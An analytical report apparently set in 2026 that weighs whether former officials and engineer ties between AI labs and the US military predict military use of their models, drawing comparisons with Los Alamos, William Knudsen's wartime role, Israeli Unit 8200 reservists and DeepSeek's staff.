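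- In August Antipov (2026), in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, an article on a Russian security news site, described the NSA as secretly testing Mythos on Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian networks.

It is unclear whether the NSA was still using Mythos in December. The August article is weak evidence that the agency was using it even then, and the BBC's report that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products may not cover the NSA. The December reports about cryptography show that the agency was still dealing closely with Anthropic, but they concern the company's research, not the agency's use of its models.

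The Anthropic engineers at the NSA are probably the most informative personnel tie in the dispute. People work inside an agency on a particular model because the agency is using it or preparing to. Anthropic had announced its advisory council in a press release, but it did not announce the engineers that way. In June, an observer relying on the designation would have concluded that the company had no military business left, though its engineers may have been supporting offensive hacking.

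Personnel ties are a poor explanation for the NSA's choice of lab. OpenAI had a former head of the agency on its board, but its February agreement left the NSA out. Anthropic's advisory council included the NSA's former cybersecurity chief, Dave Luber, who could have helped with introductions. But the agency had a simpler reason to want Anthropic's Mythos model. Part of the NSA's job is breaking into foreign networks, and Mythos was very good at that. Axios reported that even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security.

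### Five labs compared

The table covers Meta and the four companies that won awards in 2025. It lists the best-documented evidence and leaves a cell blank where there is no clear public example. A blank is only weak evidence that no example exists.

| Lab | Personnel ties | Military use | Special access | Evidence of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mulligan (Feb. 2024); Nakasone (June 2024); Weil's commission (June 2025, left OpenAI 2026); Larson (July 2025) | Award (June 2025); classified agreement (Feb. 2026); GenAI.mil (Aug. 2026); Maven (by Sept. 2026) | Cleared engineers to help classified users (Feb. 2026) | Pentagon request for "minimal refusal rates" (reported 2026); reported NSA request to pause cryptography research (2026); methods withheld after consulting government (Dec. 2026) |
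| Anthropic | Fontaine (June 2025); advisory council (Aug. 2025); James Baker (May 2026); engineers at the NSA (reported June 2026) | Classified networks (from June 2024); award (July 2025); NSA use of Mythos (reported April to Aug. 2026); Pentagon withdrawal (reported complete Oct. 2026) | Claude Gov (June 2025); Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Refusal of Pentagon terms (Feb. 2026); reported pause in cryptography research (Oct. 2026); methods withheld after consulting government (Dec. 2026) |
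| Google | | Award (July 2025); GenAI.mil (Dec. 2025); classified agreement (May 2026) | | Cryptography research reportedly stopped (Nov. 2026) |
| xAI | | Award (July 2025); classified agreement (Feb. 2026); GenAI.mil (Aug. 2026); Maven (by Sept. 2026) | | |
| Meta | Bosworth's commission (June 2025) | Headset work with Anduril (2025) | | |

Anthropic had a council full of former senior officials and still lost nearly all its Pentagon work in eight months. It is a clear counterexample to the view, implied by some writers on the revolving door, that a lab with enough former officials will get military business. Meta is a weaker counterexample, because it may not have wanted to put its models on classified networks.

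Others imply that ties are necessary. Anthropic's early work is a counterexample, because the company was on classified networks before it had most of its known ties. xAI is a weaker counterexample. It reached those networks with no well-known former security official on its staff, but Musk's position gives it connections, and SpaceX must employ many people with clearances. Labs need cleared engineers more than they need retired generals, although a partner such as Palantir can supply the engineers.

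Neither counterexample disproves the more modest claim that former officials improve a lab's chances of winning a contract, because they could do so without being necessary or sufficient. Emery and Faccio's large study of government contracts implied that a recent senior hire from an agency roughly doubles the odds of a contract with it, an effect too small to detect among five labs.

Chance alone could also explain the most striking part of the comparison, that a well-connected lab lost its Pentagon business. OpenAI and Anthropic had the most known ties of the four companies with awards. If the Pentagon had picked one of the four at random to exclude, it would have had a 50% chance of picking one of those two. The exclusion is therefore hardly evidence that connections hurt a lab.

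### Other differences between the companies

Many of Anthropic's known ties were to the Biden administration. Several of its policy staff had served on President Biden's National Security Council, and officials under Trump may have seen them as opponents. This probably hurt Anthropic, but it can't fully explain why the Trump administration cut the company off, because the Revolving Door Project counted 22 former Biden officials at OpenAI and only 14 at Anthropic. OpenAI had also hired two former aides to a Republican senator. Anthropic sought Republican ties too, adding Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board in February 2026, about two weeks before the cutoff.

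The companies also differed politically. Anthropic had supported more AI regulation than the administration wanted, and Amodei had publicly criticized the administration's policies. The two courts disagreed about how much this mattered. If Lin was right, the government punished Anthropic partly for what it said, and a quieter company might have kept its contract with the same two restrictions. Katsas's view implies that the Pentagon would have excluded any supplier that refused the term. Neither explanation depends on how many former officials a lab employed.

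Former officials also did not reliably side with the institutions they had left. The groups that filed briefs for Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit included former senior national security officials, former secretaries of the armed services, retired senior officers, and Leon Panetta, who had run both the Pentagon and the CIA. The only outside brief for the government came from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. The assumption that a former defense secretary on a lab's council will press for what the Pentagon wants is therefore likely to be wrong fairly often. The briefs for Anthropic did not persuade two of the three judges.

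Personnel ties may still have helped Anthropic before its break with the Pentagon. Former officials could have advised the company on fitting Claude into analysts' work, or reassured a nervous purchasing officer in 2025. Michael complained that the Pentagon had come to rely on one model, and the department needed more time to remove it than its own deadline allowed. A company becomes that hard to replace only by doing a lot of successful work for its customer, and the advisers and former officials could have contributed to that work. The comparison of February 2026 cannot show such help, because it records only that Anthropic lost the business, not whether it might have had less business without those ties.

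## Wartime and foreign cases

The contracts and private requests that would show what most lab ties meant in 2026 are still secret. Historians of the Second World War have the letters and production figures, so they can check whether a tie came before a change, caused it or merely accompanied it. Israel and China are useful because soldiers and engineers mix there in ways that are unusual in the United States. None of these cases can supply a likelihood ratio. People remember the wartime appointments that led to the atomic bomb or the mass production of tanks, and nobody has counted the similar appointments that led to nothing.

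### Los Alamos

The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed and built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Army's bomb project, wanted the laboratory's scientists to serve in uniform, and its director, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, agreed at first. The plan met resistance when Oppenheimer began to recruit, according to Seidel's *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*. On January 30, 1943, he met four physicists at a New York hotel. Two of them, Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, were working on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bacher asked who would have final authority over the laboratory and was "horrified" to learn that the scientists would become Army officers.

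The physicists objected mainly that officers have to obey orders. If a military superior gave an instruction on a scientific question, the whole laboratory would have to follow it and, in Oppenheimer's summary of their argument, would "lose its scientific autonomy". They also expected friction and poor morale. Oppenheimer had a practical reason to listen, because most nuclear physicists already had other war work and he thought that many who had agreed to come would reconsider. Even after he won concessions, only 15 of the 33 physicists he tried to recruit came.

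The compromise divided the work into two periods. Groves and Conant (1943), in *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*, promised that the laboratory would at first be "on a strictly civilian basis", under a contract between the War Department and the University of California. When the work moved to dangerous large-scale experiments, in January 1944 at the earliest, the scientific and engineering staff would be commissioned officers. No one hired earlier would have to accept a commission. Bacher took a job but submitted with his acceptance a resignation that would take effect if the laboratory became military. Rabi stayed at MIT and worked as a consultant. Groves never raised the matter again, and the Energy Department's history, OSTI's *Establishing Los Alamos*, confirms that militarization "never took place".

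None of the senior civilian scientists whom Oppenheimer recruited in early 1943 put on a uniform at Los Alamos, according to Seidel, but the laboratory was not independent. Under the terms that Groves and Conant set out, Oppenheimer had to achieve goals chosen by a Military Policy Committee, which consisted of a general, an admiral and a civilian chairman, Vannevar Bush. Groves had executive responsibility for the whole project. A review committee from his organization also recommended that the laboratory take on ordnance work and plutonium refining, according to *Here's your damned organization chart*.

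Because the scientists were not commissioned as officers, Oppenheimer mostly decided how they worked. Bacher and Rabi cared about who made those decisions, but they did not dispute that the government would decide what the laboratory was for. The scientists still had to follow some military rules. Oppenheimer's deputy, Edward Condon, resigned over Groves's policy of compartmentalization, which kept people from learning about work outside their own.

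The number of people in uniform at wartime Los Alamos would have been a misleading measure of the Army's control over the research. In October 1943 the Army began sending drafted technicians and young scientists there in a unit called the Special Engineer Detachment. Seidel reports in *Scientists in uniform* that the unit had 1,823 men by 1945 and that 42% of the laboratory wore uniforms. But these men had little say over the research, and the Army could hardly have steered it through soldiers who did not know what it was. Richard Feynman, who supervised some of them on punched-card calculating machines, found that the Army had not told them what their numbers meant. Once he got permission to explain, they worked at night and invented better methods.

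Some of the laboratory's scientists became soldiers without changing jobs. In February 1944 the War Department stopped deferring the draft for men under 22 who worked for the Army or its contractors. The Army then drafted some of the laboratory's young civilian scientists and assigned them back to it. This created new personnel ties on paper, but the laboratory's purpose and chain of command stayed the same.

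After the war, by contrast, the laboratory had to replace about 1,600 enlisted men as the Army discharged them, but it kept improving the bomb (Truslow and Smith, 1961, *Manhattan District History*). Anyone judging by the number of staff in uniform would have thought the laboratory was rapidly demilitarizing.

Unlike a frontier lab, Los Alamos was founded by the government to build a weapon and had no other customer, so its history is little evidence of how likely the Pentagon is to direct OpenAI or Google. It does show that a lab whose leading scientists are civilians can still be under military direction. Brynt Parmeter hoped that Detachment 201 would create an "Oppenheimer-like situation", which is a slightly odd comparison because Oppenheimer recruited his scientists by promising that they would not have to become officers.

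### Company executives in the Second World War

President Franklin Roosevelt brought business leaders to Washington to run war production, often for a token payment of a dollar a year, as described in Macmillan's *Conversion to a War Economy*. The best known was William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, who later became a general. The order of events is clear enough to compare his appointments with the military orders around them:

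- **1939:** The War and Navy Departments named a committee of executives, including the heads of U.S. Steel and AT&T, to advise on mobilizing industry if war came, as Time reported.
- **May 16, 1940:** Roosevelt asked Congress for $1.2 billion for defense, a request that nearly tripled within ten days.
- **May 26, 1940:** He announced a target of 50,000 military aircraft a year.
- **May 27, 1940:** He telephoned Knudsen, who joined a new National Defense Advisory Commission.
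- **June to August 1940:** Packard began building a plant for aircraft engines, and Chrysler signed a contract for tanks.
- **January 1941:** Roosevelt made Knudsen director general of the new Office of Production Management.
- **January 1942:** Roosevelt replaced that office with the War Production Board and made Knudsen a lieutenant general.

The money and the aircraft target came before Knudsen arrived, so his arrival did not cause the decision to rearm. Britain and France were also placing war orders in the United States in 1939 and 1940, according to *Industrial Mobilization*. The 1939 committee was an earlier and fairly good sign that officials were planning for war production, but it was a poor guide to when production would start. The following year, American soldiers on maneuvers were still using broomsticks as rifles and trucks as tanks.

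Knudsen probably affected which companies got particular orders and how soon. When Britain needed aircraft engines, he asked Edsel Ford to build them, according to HistoryNet. Edsel agreed, but his father Henry refused to make anything for the British government. Knudsen, who had once managed production at Ford, went to see Henry but could not change his mind. He then called the head of Packard, who quickly accepted. For tanks, he turned to the president of Chrysler, a neighbor and former General Motors colleague. Chrysler signed in August 1940 and finished its first tank the following April.

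These calls are better evidence of influence than the statistical studies of defense contracts, because a named person asked a named company for a specific product and the company then built it. Without Knudsen, the Army would presumably still have found someone to build its tanks, but it might have taken longer. Henry Ford's refusal also shows that personal connections can fail when a company's owner objects to the work.

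The government gained power over industry faster than it replaced the executives in its mobilization agencies. Knudsen's first commission could only "advise and consult" with the Army and Navy, while the later War Production Board set production priorities. Morrow (1942), a left-wing critic of the war effort, pointed out that "essentially the same personnel" had staffed the advisory commission, the War Production Board and the two agencies that came between them. He saw this as a sign of failure, arguing that the earlier agencies had enough power but did not use it. Whether or not he was right, counting dollar-a-year executives would not have revealed the change in the government's legal powers.

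Roosevelt named Knudsen director of production for the War Department and nominated him as a lieutenant general at the same time, according to a January 17 press report in Papers Past's *War Production*. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing a week later, and the appointment took effect on January 28, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Lieutenant General William Signius Knudsen*. No one else entered the service directly from civilian life at such a high rank, according to the American Legion's *Lt. Gen. William S. Knudsen*.

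Roosevelt told Knudsen that without the rank, generals in the field might try to overrule him. HistoryNet, drawing on Knudsen's memoir, adds that the commission was partly meant to console him for losing his job to Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive. Neither reason was a new plan to involve companies in the war. American industry had already produced more than 19,000 aircraft and 3,900 tanks by then, according to Financial History (2012).

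Comparing output before and after Knudsen became a general in January 1942 would overstate the effect of his commission. American plants built 19,200 military aircraft in 1941 and 47,873 in 1942, about two and a half times as many. But Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor the month before the commission, and in the first half of 1942 the government issued contracts worth more than the country's entire 1941 national product. Factories started in 1940 were also just beginning to produce. Packard's engine plant took 19 months to get running and was ready in about January 1942. Some of the growth after the commission therefore resulted from calls Knudsen had made as a civilian.

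Unlike the officers in Detachment 201, who keep their company jobs, Knudsen took leave from General Motors, gave up a $150,000 salary and agreed to resign from the company after 90 days. He also worked full-time on production for five years, which gave him far more opportunity to affect what companies made than an adviser who serves 14 days a year.

### Israeli reservists and Unit 8200

Davies and Abraham (March 2025) reported in *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had trained a large language model on intercepted Palestinian communications. According to The Jerusalem Post, the material included telephone conversations and text messages, and the model learned both Palestinian Arabic and Lebanese dialects. The unit wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about the people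 it was monitoring.

The Guardian's *Israel/OPT* (2025) reported that reservists had used expertise gained at Google, Meta and Microsoft to create the tool. Expertise can move this way without the company selling anything, approving the project or making an agreement with the army. An engineer learns at work how to prepare large amounts of text, train a model on it and find where the model fails. During reserve duty, the engineer applies those skills to intercepted calls, which no company would have. The army keeps the model after the engineer returns to the company.

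This matters for what observers call militarization. An army that builds its own model is clearly doing military AI work, but it isn't using a lab's model, and the work gives it no special access to one or say in what Google or Meta builds. If the unit had started from a model that a company had released publicly, that would be military use of the company's model, but an engineer's former employer is not evidence that it did. An observer who noticed many reservists at these companies could have correctly expected the army to gain AI skills, but then mistakenly looked for the result in the companies' models instead of the army's own.

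The reservists' involvement also doesn't show that their employers knew about the project or that anyone used company secrets. Published papers and open-source software contain much of what an engineer needs to train a language model. Those who worked at Google may not have worked on Gemini, since the company also has engineers working on products such as maps and advertising. It is also unclear whether Unit 8200 needed the reservists, because it has many engineers of its own. An outsider couldn't judge that without knowing how much progress the unit had made before they arrived.

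The evidence that the project existed is stronger than the evidence about the companies' role in it. A former military intelligence technologist who said he had overseen the work partly revealed it in a public talk, according to Irish Examiner's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*. The coverage is less independent than it looks, because the Guardian worked with an Israeli-Palestinian outlet and a Hebrew-language one on a single investigation, and other newspapers repeated its findings. The accounts also differ on whether the tool was finished. The Guardian wrote that the unit had built it, while +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* described one still in development that "could accelerate" arrests. That phrase is a warning about what the model might do, not a report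 that anyone had used it to arrest people.

Reserve service is a weak indicator in Israel for another reason. Most young Jewish citizens must serve in the military, and many remain in the reserves, so almost any technology company with an Israeli office will employ reservists. The same share of reservists would be much more unusual at a lab in San Francisco.

### Staff backgrounds at Chinese labs

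Public evidence about personnel ties between Chinese labs and the Chinese military is thin. The most detailed study of a leading lab's staff covers DeepSeek, whose models attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. In *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined the 223 people credited on the company's five main technical papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. According to the Hoover Institution, the think tank where Zegart works, they could reliably trace the careers of 201 DeepSeek researchers, 171 of whom belonged to Chinese universities or research institutes at the time.

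Zegart and Johnston asked whether the United States still has an advantage in AI talent, and their headline figures do not separate military from civilian institutions. The 171 would include a computer vision researcher at a public university, so the figure is not a count of people with ties to the Chinese state's security services. The authors whose histories they could not trace might include someone with a military past, but they might equally be students who had published very little.

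*DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, a later update by Johnston and Zegart, identifies 80 researchers with some US affiliation, most of whom are now in China. They took American research methods with them, much as the Israeli reservists took skills from their companies. But they went to universities and a private company, and the career figures do not show whether any of those methods reached the military.

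Without better evidence, an observer might look at where a lab's staff studied. Several large Chinese engineering universities, such as Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, have long-standing links to the defense industry, but they also train many engineers who go on to make phones, cars and games. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in ten Chinese AI engineers has a degree from such a university. A lab with no interest in military work that hired 200 Chinese AI engineers would then employ about 20 graduates of defense-linked universities. A headline about those 20 would sound alarming, even though ordinary hiring would explain the number.

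The degree would be informative only if labs with military work employed many more such graduates. If the share were 12% at those labs and 10% elsewhere, finding the degree in one randomly chosen engineer would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. Counting many graduates would add little evidence, because companies tend to recruit repeatedly from the same campuses. A useful study would compare a lab's staff with engineers of the same age and specialty at companies that do no defense work.

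A recent job at a military institution is better evidence of a personnel tie than an old degree. The National University of Defense Technology belongs to the Chinese military, so a researcher who worked there last year and now works at a lab has a real tie. Someone who took a first degree in Harbin ten years ago may never have met a military officer. Military rank, or current posts at both a lab and a military institute, would be even stronger evidence.

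If a Chinese lab had no staff with ties to national security institutions, that would be only weak evidence against militarization. China's National Intelligence Law requires organizations to assist state intelligence work, so the government has a legal basis for asking a lab for help without placing anyone on its staff. Similarly, military authority at Los Alamos came from the way the government set up the project.

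### Whether the tie came first

The table compares the cases by the order of events and the likely effect of each tie. Knudsen appears twice because his civilian appointment and his commission had very different effects.

| Personnel tie | Related change | Order | Likely effect of the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned commissions at Los Alamos | Government control of the laboratory's goals | Control existed, but the commissions never came | None |
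| Drafted technicians at Los Alamos | Same | Control came first | More labor, but no more control |
| Knudsen's civilian appointment, May 1940 | Engine and tank production deals, summer 1940 | After the decision to rearm, before these deals | Probably faster deals, and some influence on which companies got them |
| Knudsen's commission, January 1942 | Rapid growth in output, 1942 | After the first large orders, before most of the growth | Small, mainly more authority with other generals |
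| Reservists with company experience in Unit 8200 | The army's own language model | Company experience came before their work on the model | Plausible contribution of know-how, size unknown |
| DeepSeek researchers' university backgrounds | No military change established | Unknown | Unknown |

Both of Knudsen's appointments came before a large increase in production, so timing alone cannot show that the first mattered and the second mostly didn't. But for the first, there is a record of what he did afterward, including which executives he called and what their companies agreed to build. The closest parallel among the labs is Burke's account of Joseph Larson's work on OpenAI's February 2026 agreement. There is no comparable public account of what Anthropic's advisory council did for the company, even though its membership is more impressive.
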